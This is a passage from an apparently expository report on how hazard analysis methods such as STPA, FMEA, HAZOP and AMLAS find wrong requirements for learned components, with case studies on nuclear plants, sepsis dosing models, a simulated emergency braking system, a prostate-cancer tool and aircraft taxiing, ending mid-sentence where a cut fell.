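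The researchers measured "recall" as the number of requirements a method produced divided by the total from all three methods. They sorted the requirements into types, such as missing input or wrong output, and measured "coverage" as the share of types found among a method's requirements.

| Mean result | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 23.1% | 32.6% | 44.3% |
| Coverage | 40.0% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
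| Time | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

The differences in effectiveness between all three methods were statistically significant. STPA took 23% longer than FMEA but produced 36% more requirements, so the extra time doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. The STPA groups came close to the two-hour limit and might have found more requirements with more time. The students rated the methods about equally easy to understand and use.

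"Recall" normally means the share of a known set of correct answers that a method finds, but Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had no such set, so they used the total the students had written down. The three averages add up to exactly 100%, which would not happen if two methods had produced the same requirement and the researchers had counted it only once. It's hard to believe that three groups analysed the same train door without a single requirement in common, so the total probably includes duplicates. In that case, 44.3% is STPA's share of the three lists combined, and it doesn't show how many of STPA's requirements the other methods missed.

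This measure also ignores how important each requirement is. One team analysing Uber's test vehicle might list 40 requirements, none about people who cross away from a crosswalk, while another lists 15, including one that covers them. The first team would score 73% and the second 27%.

Coverage better measures how well a method finds omissions, but STPA's lead over FMEA here is small. The published averages, medians and standard deviations are consistent with a scheme of ten requirement types, of which the STPA groups covered six, seven and eight and the FMEA groups five, six and eight. The scheme may also have favoured STPA, because Abdulkhaleq and Wagner took part of it from a book by STPA's developer, Nancy Leveson.

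The comparison is based on only nine group reports, three for each method. The participants had little experience of safety analysis, and FMEA in particular depends on knowing how components fail. The researchers acknowledge that the results may not apply to professionals, and planned to repeat the study with industry experts.

### Failures at real nuclear plants

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, tested hazard analysis methods on past incidents. Engineers at its member companies had complained that traditional analyses worked less well on digital control systems. EPRI compared six methods, including the four described above, and presented the results to advisers to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The transcript is NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013).

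One incident involved the pumps that supply cooling water to a plant's condenser. The control system had two communication modules in one cabinet. One failed, and while technicians were removing it they dropped a screw, which short-circuited the board behind the modules and disabled the other. This cut one half of the control system off from the other. The designers had set the valves at the pumps to close if they lost their signal, so two running pumps stopped delivering water. At full power, the plant needed four pumps, so it shut down.

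EPRI's FMEA had missed this possibility. Its analysts considered failures one at a time and concluded that if the main controller failed, the standby would take over with no effect on the plant. The fault tree showed pairs of electronic components that could stop too many pumps if both failed, which surprised the analysts because the system seemed to have plenty of spare capacity. It also showed that the valves' response to a lost signal mattered. The HAZOP team then asked what would happen if there was "no" signal, and thought of a fault in the shared board that could make two modules fail together.

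These results depend on the analysts as well as the methods. Bruce Geddes, who presented the case for EPRI, said that people with 30 years' experience of FMEA could and should have included the faulty board. A trained leader from Rolls-Royce helped the HAZOP team, which was looking for a way to find an incident that EPRI already knew about. Committee member John Stetkar suggested that the limitation might lie with the person doing the FMEA. He also noticed that a table from EPRI's fault tree example left out the possibility of closed valves opening by themselves, though EPRI's analyst believed that the full tree included it.

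In another incident, operators began a routine test of a pump system that injects coolant into a reactor, and the system turned itself off. Everything had worked as designed. EPRI gave a block diagram of the system to John Thomas and Blandine Antoine, STPA researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Three days later they returned a list of things that could make the system behave incorrectly, which included the actual cause. Geddes told the committee that neither an FMEA of the components nor a fault tree would have shown that cause.

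An assessor most needs a hazard analysis for errors like this one, because testing each part against its specification would have found nothing wrong. But this is only one case, and in the cooling-water case the team found the actual cause using HAZOP, although Teikari repeats a claim that STPA was the only method in EPRI's comparison to identify a real accident unknown to the analysts. The STPA analysts were also specialists from the group that had developed the method, so their skill may have contributed as much to the result as the method's four steps.

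EPRI concluded that no single method was sufficient and that engineers had to combine several, according to NRC's *Certification of the Minutes of the Meeting of the ACRS Subcommittee* (2015), which records a later presentation. Engineers may be able to combine methods without repeating all the work. EPRI's Ray Torok had suggested in 2013 that analysts could start from the serious events and then examine only the components relevant to those events. He guessed that this might reduce an FMEA from 1,000 pages to 100.

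### The US regulator's trial of STPA

The NRC later wanted to know whether its own staff could use STPA to review applications from the nuclear industry. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, 2021) reports on seminars and workshops with 59 employees, including inspectors, researchers and managers. Some were newly hired, and others had more than 20 years' experience.

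In the workshops, randomly chosen groups of two to eight people analysed two real systems from nuclear plants. Professional teams had checked both systems by standard methods but overlooked flaws that later led to incidents. The participants, who didn't know this, received a general description, applied STPA, and handed in their results before they learned what had happened. Every group found real flaws in the design or the requirements, and groups of about four or more gave the most consistent results.

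This is better evidence on missing requirements than the Stuttgart experiment, because it compares the results with flaws that actually mattered. The participants were also new to STPA, so it is less likely that the EPRI case succeeded only because of its two specialists' expertise. But no group used FMEA or HAZOP on the same descriptions. A fresh team using any method might have noticed something the original designers had missed, especially in systems the organisers had chosen because they contained flaws. Thomas doesn't count the known flaws each group missed or the unfounded concerns it raised. He is also the MIT researcher from the EPRI case and a co-author of the *STPA Handbook*, so the two most favourable results are not independent.

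The NRC staff liked STPA but had reservations about relying on it. They lacked criteria for judging whether an analyst was competent or an analysis was good, and didn't know what other evidence they would need besides the analysis. They were most concerned about a plant that had no backup of a different design because its safety case claimed that STPA had identified all significant hazards. Their success in the workshops couldn't justify such a claim, since finding a flaw doesn't show that no others remain.

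### Longer lists and important requirements

In several studies, analysts using STPA listed more items than analysts using older methods, but how often the additional items matter is much less clear. Teikari describes a 2012 thesis by Y. Song, who applied STPA to a shutdown system at the Darlington nuclear plant in Canada and compared the results with an earlier FMEA. Song found more hazards, more types of failure and more causes, but none of the additions was particularly significant. This would be expected if the original FMEA had been thorough, and STPA may add more where the earlier work was poor.

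A study of a Japanese spacecraft that carries cargo to the International Space Station was more encouraging. The STPA analysts found every cause in the existing fault trees and added others, such as delayed commands and delayed feedback. These at least differ in kind from broken components. Delay could also plausibly cause harm in a car with a learned detector, as the emergency brake example shows. But the analysts included Leveson, and they had the advantage of working after the fault trees were made.

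Counting results can also make an analysis seem to have added more than it did. After EPRI concluded that no method was enough alone, Sandia National Laboratories helped it combine STPA with fault trees. Analysts use STPA to identify unsafe commands, then add them to a fault tree alongside the hardware failures. Williams and Clark (2019), in *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis*, tried this on a fictional but realistic system that feeds water to two steam generators. The original fault tree had 36 minimal cut sets, and the combined one had 256.

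Most of this sevenfold increase seems to come from multiplying the causes of failure in one generator by those in the other, because the unwanted event requires both to fail. If the hardware of each could fail in 6 ways, the tree would have 6 × 6 = 36 combinations. Adding 10 unsafe commands for each generator gives 16 × 16 = 256. The breakdown fits this explanation exactly, with 36 combinations of only hardware failures, 100 of only unsafe commands and 120 of both. The 220 new combinations could therefore come from just 20 new commands, or fewer if the same command affects both generators. An engineer would write requirements for these commands rather than for each combination.

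The combined tree helps analysts see where requirements are needed. Williams and Clark found that 8 of the 18 digital components appeared in none of the combinations, so a team could concentrate on the other 10. They did not calculate probabilities for the combinations, though, and ranking them by risk would require estimating how often each unsafe command occurs. For a learned detector, that would again require estimating how long its errors last, which is difficult.

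To test whether a method finds the requirements that matter, researchers need a standard independent of the requirements it produces. EPRI and NRC both used past incidents. Mylius cites another example from Google, where two engineers worked part-time for five months on an STPA of one of the company's services. They found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The study concerned reliability, not safety, but it judged the findings by their consequences. A stronger test would give several teams the same system without its history, have them use different methods, and count the known flaws each team missed.

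### Hazard analysis for learned components

To find wrong requirements in a learned component, analysts also have to examine its labels and training objective. A team using HAZOP can apply the guide words to the labels as well as to the component's output. In the emergency brake example, "part of" would lead the team to consider whether the labels cover only some of the people on the road, and "other than" whether they record something different from what the system needs.

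STPA already allows people and organisations to be controllers, so an analyst can include the developers in the control structure. The developers control the model by choosing its labels and objective and deciding whether to release it, and their feedback is the test results. A diagram of this loop for the hospital algorithm would have shown feedback about cost but none about patients' health. Releasing a model that underestimates the needs of sick patients is an unsafe command. In step 4, the analyst would ask why the developers might believe the release was safe, and would find that they tested the model against its own label. The analyst must still ask what the feedback measures, but the method leads to that question.

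Researchers have begun to apply STPA to AI systems and to the process of developing them. Mylius mentions Rismani and colleagues (2024), who used it on case studies of narrow-purpose AI systems, and Ayvali (2025), who applied it to the wider development process. The car industry has used STPA on autonomous vehicles. In 2022, the engineering society SAE International published recommended practices for STPA. It began them for cars and then extended them to other industries.

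Mylius writes about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. In 2025, when he wrote, their developers' published safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but did not describe a systematic way of finding hazards. He applied the four steps to one published scenario, in which a company uses a model internally for research, and identified causes of harm that he thinks an unstructured analysis might miss. This shows that analysts can use the method on such systems, but not how much it helps them, because he did not compare his results with those from a different method applied to the same scenario.

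Step 1 is harder for a general-purpose model than for an emergency brake. The brake has one command and a short list of losses, while people may use the model for almost anything. Mylius therefore analyses the system around the model, including the filters, monitors and people who review its work. This is a sensible place to look for missing requirements, since a safeguard that works perfectly by itself may still fail if another gives it misleading information. The analysis does little to reveal a wrong training objective unless it also covers the training process.

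Mylius also suggests that language models could do more of the work if analysts follow a systematic method. Step 3 is a good candidate because experts get tired of answering so many questions. A system with 30 commands needs at least 120, four for each command. A language model could draft every answer for an expert to check.

The Stuttgart measure of recall would be a poor way to test this idea. If an expert listed 20 requirements and a language model listed 180, the model would score 90% even if most of its suggestions were trivial. Comparing the model's list with the expert's would be better, but would give the model no credit for finding a hazard that the expert had missed. Testing the model against past incidents would avoid both problems, but researchers would need incidents that were unpublished when the model was trained. Otherwise, a model that proposed a requirement for pedestrians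 outside crosswalks could simply be repeating what investigators wrote about the crash in Tempe.

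## What errors have hazard-led studies found in real learned components?

Few teams seem to have published a hazard analysis of a real learned component along with the resulting requirements. The most detailed examples cover an emergency brake in a driving simulator, a system for detecting prostate cancer, and programs that recommend drug doses for sepsis.

### A reward for survival

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors give intravenous fluids, and if these don't restore the patient's blood pressure, they add vasopressors, which are drugs that raise it. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020) puts hospital mortality at over 40% for patients who need vasopressors. Doctors still disagree about how to balance the two treatments.

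Researchers at Imperial College London built the AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning program, to learn better doses of fluid and vasopressor from hospital records. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes how they trained it on 17,083 intensive care patients. They divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and sorted the patient's condition in each block into one of 750 states. The program suggests a dose of each treatment for every block. In training, it received a positive reward if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and a negative one if the patient had died.

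Survival is a more direct target than the cost label in the hospital algorithm, but the reward is the same for a patient who recovers fully as for one who survives a stroke caused by too much vasopressor. The reward also comes only at the end, so nothing in the specification marks a particular dose as dangerous.

Jeter and colleagues soon raised a related concern, that the program would give vasopressors to patients whose blood pressure was normal. In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), the developers accepted that the program might have learned some incorrect decisions and said it was not ready for clinical use.

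### Sudden changes of dose

Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) carried out a hazard analysis on a similar program in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. They adapted an earlier reinforcement learning model for sepsis, not the AI Clinician itself. The adapted model's reward was +15 if the patient survived for 90 days and −15 otherwise, with intermediate rewards based on organ failure and blood lactate levels.

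The team consisted of two safety engineers, two machine learning engineers and an intensive care consultant. They mapped how doctors and nurses would use the model, then applied SHARD, a version of HAZOP for computer systems, to the delivery of vasopressors. They identified six hazards: a patient might receive no vasopressor, an unnecessary one, the wrong one, the wrong dose, a late dose, or a dose very different from the one before. They didn't consider vasopressors given too early, because researchers were still studying whether earlier treatment helps.

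The body clears a common vasopressor within minutes, so a sharp drop in the dose can make blood pressure collapse. A sharp rise can disturb the heart's rhythm or cause a stroke. Jia and colleagues listed 19 possible causes of a sudden change in dose, including a kinked tube and a nurse's arithmetic error. Five lay in the model's inputs, reward, loss function, settings and training data. Their main requirement was that sudden changes in the recommended dose "shall be close to clinician practice".

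The model chose between five levels of vasopressor, from zero to a typical dose of 0.786 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The researchers treated any change of more than 0.75 between consecutive doses as dangerous, and counted how many of 2,160 test patients had at least one such change.

| Source of the doses | Patients with a change above 0.75 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' recorded decisions | 60 | 3% |
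| Original model | 756 | 35% |
| Modified model | 170 | 8% |

The original model's result is strong evidence of a missing requirement. Training rewarded the model for patient survival and healthier organs, but did not discourage it from jumping between no vasopressor and the highest dose.

Jia and colleagues made two changes. They added the change from the previous dose to the model's inputs, and they added a penalty to its loss function:

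λ × max(|V| − 0.75, 0),

where V is the recommended dose minus the previous dose, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The number of patients with a dangerous change fell by 77.5%.

They concluded that the modified model met the requirement, although its rate was still almost three times the doctors'. The requirement doesn't define "close" numerically, so a reviewer can't tell whether they were right.

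The threshold also fits the hazard poorly. There are five dose levels, and only a change between zero and the top level exceeds 0.75. Going from the lowest active level, typically 0.04, to the top level is a change of 0.746, so the model could increase a patient's dose almost twentyfold in one step without incurring the penalty or appearing in the table. Some of the improvement might consist of jumps that shrank from 0.786 to 0.746, and the published counts can't rule this out.

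It is also unclear which change helped, because Jia and colleagues made both at once. The penalty as printed could hardly have worked by itself. Training adjusts a network in tiny steps according to how each step affects the loss, but the recommended dose moves only between fixed levels, so a tiny step almost never changes this penalty. In the text, they instead describe a penalty on the model's estimates of future reward, which suggests their code differs from the formula.

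The hazard analysis may not have been the first to reveal the problem. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) had already pointed out that such programs consider only the patient's current state when they recommend a vasopressor dose. The 2021 study refers readers to that paper for details of the modified model. The later analysis places the problem among other hazards and traces its causes, but an intensive care doctor could have noticed it by looking through the recommendations. *ICU-Sepsis* (2024), a paper by other researchers, presents a simulated treatment task for testing learning algorithms. It cites the 2020 paper and warns that programs trained on the task may also change doses abruptly.

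### Four unsafe scenarios

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) used the principles of AMLAS to examine the AI Clinician itself. The team, which included some of the program's developers, used expert opinion and medical literature to define four scenarios in which a patient probably receives too much or too little of either treatment. They then counted how often doctors had made the unsafe decision in records with 984,269 decision points.

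| Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | Times the condition arose | Doctors' unsafe decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| High blood pressure | Highest dose of vasopressor | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| Low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | Highest dose of fluid | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

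Overall, doctors made 21,489 unsafe decisions. The original AI Clinician, which had learned from the doctors and was rewarded only for survival, recommended 20,079, so by this measure it was slightly safer. It did better than the doctors in three scenarios, and the difference in the third row of the table was not statistically significant.

Festor and colleagues then subtracted 30 points, a figure they chose by trial and error, from the reward for every unsafe decision in the training data and retrained the program. The retrained program recommended 18,929 unsafe decisions, 12% fewer than the doctors made but only 6% fewer than the original program recommended.

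Festor and colleagues also report that the change hardly affected performance. The estimated value of the program's decisions fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with about 0 for the doctors. They acknowledge that the scores before and after the change don't measure the same thing, because the value is the program's expected reward, which now includes the penalties. They did not estimate how many patients would live or die under either version.

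The new requirements need validation too. When patients had low blood pressure, doctors made the "unsafe" decision more than half the time. Doctors may have tolerated the low pressure on purpose, since these patients tended to be less ill in other respects, though many of the decisions may have been mistakes. Festor and colleagues also suspect that the records include some dying patients whom doctors had stopped treating actively, and others who needed unusually high blood pressure after a brain haemorrhage. A flat 30-point penalty discourages sound decisions in such cases as well as dangerous ones.

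None of the four scenarios covers a sudden change of dose, although Jia worked on both studies. A program could avoid all four and still switch a patient between no vasopressor and a high dose every four hours. Festor and colleagues name other hazards they left out, such as giving large amounts of fluid to patients with heart failure. The two studies therefore tested for different dangers in nearly the same task, and a program that passed one study's tests could still be unsafe by the other's standards.

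### SMIRK and the problem of false braking

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. SMIRK is designed to operate only on a country road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When the radar detects an object that the car would reach within four seconds, a learned detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a "safety cage", which includes another learned model, rejects the image if it differs too much from the training data. Otherwise, the car brakes.

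A workshop with all the project's partners identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake for something that isn't one, which the team calls ghost braking. They rated missing a pedestrian as more severe, but ghost braking as harder to control, because a driver can brake when SMIRK misses a pedestrian but can't counteract an unexpected emergency stop.

SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues divided this system requirement into a requirement to identify pedestrians and a requirement to reject false input that doesn't resemble the training data. The second requirement doesn't cover the whole hazard, because a shop dummy lying in the road isn't a pedestrian but may look enough like one to pass the safety cage.

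Borg and colleagues then set numerical limits for the detector, such as an accuracy of 93% within 80 metres. The hazards explain why the limits exist, but not why they have these particular values. Borg and colleagues adapted most of the values from earlier publications, including an example in York's AMLAS guidance, and tested whether SMIRK could meet the limits.

Building the safety case changed the requirements. Reviewers from the partner organisations each read the requirements document and then discussed it at a formal inspection. As a result, the team added two requirements, that SMIRK must identify pedestrians of any size and of any appearance. The size requirement proved relevant in later tests, where the detector and safety cage together found 99.4% of the children within 80 metres but only 76% of those further away. Distances beyond 80 metres were outside SMIRK's operating conditions,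 so the team recorded the weakness and did not change the model.

The tests also showed that the limit on false positives, set at 0.1% of images to control ghost braking, did not match that hazard. A detection counts as a false positive whenever its box overlaps too little with the labelled one, even if there is a pedestrian inside. In the final tests with the safety cage, most of the remaining false positives were badly drawn boxes around distant children, for whom braking would have been correct. Borg and colleagues explain the difference and use "ghost braking" only for the behaviour of the whole car, but they kept the requirement unchanged.

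The safety cage reduced false positives at the cost of more missed pedestrians. These are the results on the data reserved for independent testing:

| Measure | Written limit | Detector alone | Detector with safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives per image, within 80 metres | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 metres | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 metres | 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

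The last result exceeds the written limit. The requirement is that at least 99% of sequences have no more than one miss, so at most 1% may have more. The test report uses a limit of 3% and records a pass. Readers can find this discrepancy because the team published the requirement and the result together, but the safety case does not explain it.

One of SMIRK's design rules makes the misses worse because once the safety cage has rejected an object, the system keeps treating it as an anomaly whatever later images show. The rule makes sense for a traffic cone, but if the cage wrongly rejects a pedestrian once, the car will ignore that person for the rest of its approach.

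In simulated driving, SMIRK began to brake at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with pedestrians and did not brake for any of the geometric shapes used as false targets. It still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios. In one of them, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car at 3 m/s, and the car hit them at 15.99 m/s, down from 16 m/s. If it had braked at 7 m/s² from the start, it would have slowed to about 6 m/s. Borg and colleagues don't explain why it slowed so little. The scenario counted as a pass because SMIRK was only required to begin braking. A requirement on the speed at impact would have exposed the problem.

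### A prostate-cancer system in hospital

The prostate-cancer tool that Paterson and colleagues mention is the Paige Prostate Suite, which three hospital trusts in England tried. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) covers its use at one of them. The software analyses digital images of biopsy slides. If it classes a slide as suspicious, it marks the most suspicious spot, shows a map of all the suspicious tissue, and grades the cancer.

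The company, Paige, trained the detector with one label per slide, cancerous or benign, taken from the pathologist's report. The labels therefore don't show which parts of a slide the map should mark. A tester who compares only the slide-level answers would still count a map that leaves out half the tumour as a success.

Jia and colleagues applied SHARD to the hospital's workflow and found eight hazards. In one, the system gives a correct positive result but its map marks only part of the tumour. In three others, the map also marks healthy tissue, the map marks only healthy tissue, or the grade differs from the pathologist's. They compared their list with the hazard log from the system's development, which already contained a general hazard, false quantification or grading of cancer. They describe these four hazards as more refined definitions of it.

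The development log therefore mentioned the problem, but only vaguely. Jia and colleagues conclude that they found new hazards that developers could not have identified, but their own comparison does not fully support this. The case is also weaker evidence that assumption A1.1 was false than Paterson and colleagues' summary suggests. The added detail is still useful, because nobody could derive a requirement for the map from a hazard as general as "false quantification".

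The team judged the incomplete map unlikely and its consequences minor, and it doesn't appear in the three patient cases they describe. On one slide they saw, though, the software correctly detected cancer but pointed to healthy tissue. The map on that slide included the real tumour, which was 0.6 millimetres long, and some healthy areas.

This kind of error had already misled a pathologist in an earlier study, before Paige added the map. The pathologist correctly diagnosed cancer, saw that the software had marked a harmless spot, and changed the diagnosis to benign. The software's answer for the slide was correct, so a slide-level test would not have counted an error. The map makes this mistake less likely, but it also introduced the three map-related hazards.

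The clearest example of a problem created by deployment was that a result could be attached to the wrong patient. The hospital did not want Paige's software to have access to patients' identities, so its staff removed the identifying details before sending each image and had to match the results to patients afterwards. The hospital responded by generating a unique link for each patient's results.

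The analysis led to no change in the learned model, which Paige locks before release. But Jia and colleagues question how developers measure such models. A standard score for agreement on cancer grades may treat all confusions between neighbouring grades alike, although confusing patterns 3 and 4 may do more harm than confusing 4 and 5.

Oxford University Hospitals reports that the wider trial covered biopsies from more than 1,000 men and showed that hospitals could deploy the software safely in their computer systems. However, Jia and colleagues had no data on how often each hazard occurred, so they estimated likelihood from the team's experience.

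### How far the evidence goes

People with a stake in the methods or products produced most of this evidence. The AI Clinician study was a project of the programme that developed AMLAS, according to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands*. The university's web page for the project, *Safety of the AI clinician*, lists both the 2021 and 2022 sepsis papers. Contributors to the prostate study included York researchers, the leader of the hospital trial, and a current and a former Paige employee. These researchers had reasons to present the analyses as successful, though that doesn't make the counts wrong.

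SMIRK is the main exception. Borg and colleagues believe theirs was the first complete use of AMLAS by people who hadn't developed it, although they invited the developers to give a workshop. Their experience suggests that outsiders can follow the method, but is less encouraging about whether it finds wrong requirements. The inspection added two broad requirements, and the published case still contains a limit that the results exceed.

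None of the studies had a control group, such as a similar team that reviewed the same component without a hazard analysis. The sepsis work offers only a rough comparison. Jeter and colleagues questioned the use of vasopressors at normal blood pressure without a published hazard analysis, and the problem of sudden dose changes was published a year before the hazard analysis that lists it. Medical knowledge might explain much of what the teams found.

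Hazard analyses that find errors are probably also more likely to be published. A team that spends months on an analysis and finds nothing wrong has little to report, though a company that finds a serious error may prefer to correct it quietly. The published cases therefore can't show how often a hazard analysis finds a wrong requirement, or how many it misses.

There is also no evidence yet that the changed requirements prevented harm. The sepsis studies compared recommendations with old records, and SMIRK has never controlled a real car. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, found that most evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment was still retrospective. A prospective trial could show whether patients do better when a program follows the new dosing requirements.

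## Can testing reveal that the requirement itself is wrong?

Ordinary tests can't reveal a wrong requirement, because their labels, metric and threshold come from the same specification as the training data. To expose one, the tester needs something from outside the specification, such as a definition of an accident, a model of the rest of the system, or a second model that met the same requirement in a different way.

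### Simulating a component that exactly meets its requirement

Paterson and colleagues give only a sentence to the simulations that AMLAS suggests for validating requirements. A team could carry one out in five steps:

1. Define an accident by what happens to the whole system, for example that the car enters a junction without stopping.
2. Run the scenarios with a perfect component that reads the true state of the world from the simulator. Any accident at this stage has its cause elsewhere in the system.
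3. Substitute an artificial component that makes as many errors as the requirement permits.
4. Vary everything the requirement leaves open, such as when the errors occur and how long they last.
5. If an accident happens while the component still meets its requirement, change the requirement or the rest of the system, and start again.

The stop-sign requirement is correct detection in 95% of frames within 80 metres, applied to each sign separately. If a car travels at 20 metres per second and takes 20 images a second, starting 80 metres from the sign, it takes one image per metre. The detector may therefore miss the sign in four of the 80 images. The car brakes after ten detections in a row and decelerates at 4 m/s², so it needs 50 metres to stop once it starts braking.

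| Images in which the detector misses the sign | Detection rate | Distance left when braking starts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 11, 12 and 13 | 95% | 58 metres | Stops 8 metres before the sign |
| 10, 20, 30 and 40 | 95% | 31 metres | Passes the sign at 12.3 m/s (28 mph) |

Both detectors meet the requirement, but one causes an accident. For the lane detector, the dangerous errors came in an unbroken run. Here, four misses in a row are harmless wherever they fall, but spread-out misses are dangerous because each one restarts the count. A team that knew only the detection rate could not tell which pattern to worry about. The simulation also shows that the team could change the braking rule instead of the requirement. If the car braked after ten detections in any twelve images, it would stop in time in both cases.

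There are about 1.6 million ways to place four misses among 80 images. A computer can try them all in a model this simple, but not in a realistic simulator with traffic and weather. A team that finds no accident in such a simulator has only learned about the patterns it tried. The team also needs the right scenarios and a complete definition of an accident. For example, Uber's missing requirement causes no accidents in a simulation where nobody crosses away from a crosswalk, and braking for no reason looks safe if the team counts only collisions and no vehicle follows the car.

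The same idea works without a simulator when records show what a perfect component would have predicted. The developers of the hospital algorithm could have ranked past patients by their actual costs in the following year and checked how ill the rejected patients were. Even this perfect ranking would have rejected many sick Black patients. But the check would have exposed the problem only if someone had first decided that rejecting a sick patient counted as a failure.

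In an assurance argument, an accident found this way is a defeater for the claim that the requirement is adequate. A maturity scale could also give teams credit for running the simulations and resolving the problems they reveal. Like PCMM, it should not deduct points for finding problems.

### Working back from safety to the component

Engineers can sometimes calculate what a component has to do, instead of guessing a requirement and trying to break it. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its angle to it. A controller then steers the aircraft straight ahead, left or right. The aircraft must stay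 within 8 metres of the line and point no more than 35 degrees away from it.

Păsăreanu and colleagues looked for the weakest condition on the network's estimates that would keep the system safe. This condition rules out only the sequences of estimates that could lead to a violation, so a network can cause a violation in this system if and only if it breaks the condition. Requiring the network to always be right would also ensure safety if the controller was sound, but that is stricter than necessary.

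They first checked the controller and a model of the aircraft's movement with perfect estimates, and found no violations. They then let the estimates take any value, however wrong. A program found every sequence that ended in a violation and worked backwards to the estimates that made the violation possible. To keep the calculation finite, they divided position and angle into three ranges each, which gives nine possible estimates.

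The table shows the result for three true positions. The last two columns combine this result with error rates that the team measured for TaxiNet on 11,108 images, on the assumption that errors in position and angle are independent.

| True state of the aircraft | Safe estimates, out of nine | How often TaxiNet is exactly right | How often its estimate is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the line, pointing straight | 9 | 65% | 100% |
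| Right of the line, pointing straight | 6 | 41% | 88% |
| Right of the line, pointing right | 3 | 31% | 74% |

When the aircraft is near the line and pointing straight, one wrong command can't take it off the taxiway, so any estimate is safe for the moment. When it is already to the right and pointing further right, only a left turn is safe, and only three estimates produce a left turn. An ordinary accuracy requirement treats errors in these two situations alike. A developer could raise TaxiNet's average accuracy by improving it near the line, where errors matter least, and leave the aircraft just as likely to run off the edge once it has drifted.

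TaxiNet seems to have developed in roughly this way. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) found in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* that it performed best on the centre line, and suggested this was because it was trained mainly on runs that followed the line.

The calculated conditions were small enough for people to read. With three position ranges, the condition had 7 states, while the model of the controller and aircraft had 99. With 101 ranges, the condition had 301 states and the model had 92,709, and the calculation took 82 seconds on a laptop. Păsăreanu and colleagues reported that their industrial partner was using the results to help work out requirements for the network.

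They also tried the condition as a monitor that halts the system when the estimates become unsafe. Because an aircraft's true position is unknown in service, the monitor has to rely on the estimates alone, which makes it stricter. In the model it prevented every violation, but the probability of a halt approached 1 as runs got longer, even with the more accurate of two networks. The condition therefore seems more useful to developers as a requirement than to operators as a safety device.

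A weakest condition gives a yes or no answer, but a team may want to know how likely an accident is with the network it has. In the closed-loop study, Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and network with a table of measured error rates and calculated the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway. They had to assume that the test images were representative and that conditions would not change.

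In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) showed how much depends on that assumption. They divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark. The network estimated the aircraft's angle correctly in 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones. They then calculated an upper limit on the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the line within 40 timesteps, if it is very likely to start on the line and pointing straight.

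| Lighting | Highest probability of straying too far |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Bright and dark images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is about ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. A requirement set for average conditions would have the same fault, and grouping the images by light level exposes it. But someone has to suspect that light matters before grouping the images this way, and grouping them by runway or season might have shown no difference.

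*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) gives a general form for this kind of requirement, called a "perception contract", which lists the outputs that the perception component may produce for each true state of the system. The list must include every output the real component produces in a stated part of the environment, and the system must remain safe whichever permitted output it receives. A contract can allow an error where it is harmless and forbid the same error where it is dangerous, which the stop-sign and lane-detector thresholds could not do.

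All of this work assumes that engineers can model the controller and the vehicle accurately and have stated the safety limits correctly. The TaxiNet limits cover only the edge of the taxiway and the aircraft's angle, so a network that satisfied the weakest condition could still steer the aircraft along the line into a parked fuel truck. The calculation also helps little with the hospital algorithm, because nobody has a model of doctors and patients precise enough to work backwards from.

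Where such a model exists, the result suits an assurance argument well because it explains why meeting the component's requirement makes the system safe, which AMLAS leaves to judgement. Păsăreanu and colleagues say it may be infeasible to prove that a large network meets its condition, so the team would still have to test the network. A maturity score could use the share of test images with a safe estimate instead of accuracy.

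### Scoring errors by their effect on the vehicle's plan

Many driving systems have no model simple enough for this kind of calculation, but they do have a planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed using a planner to judge the detector. They trained a neural network on recorded traffic to predict where a car will go, given the objects around it. They ran it once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and measured how far the two predictions differed:

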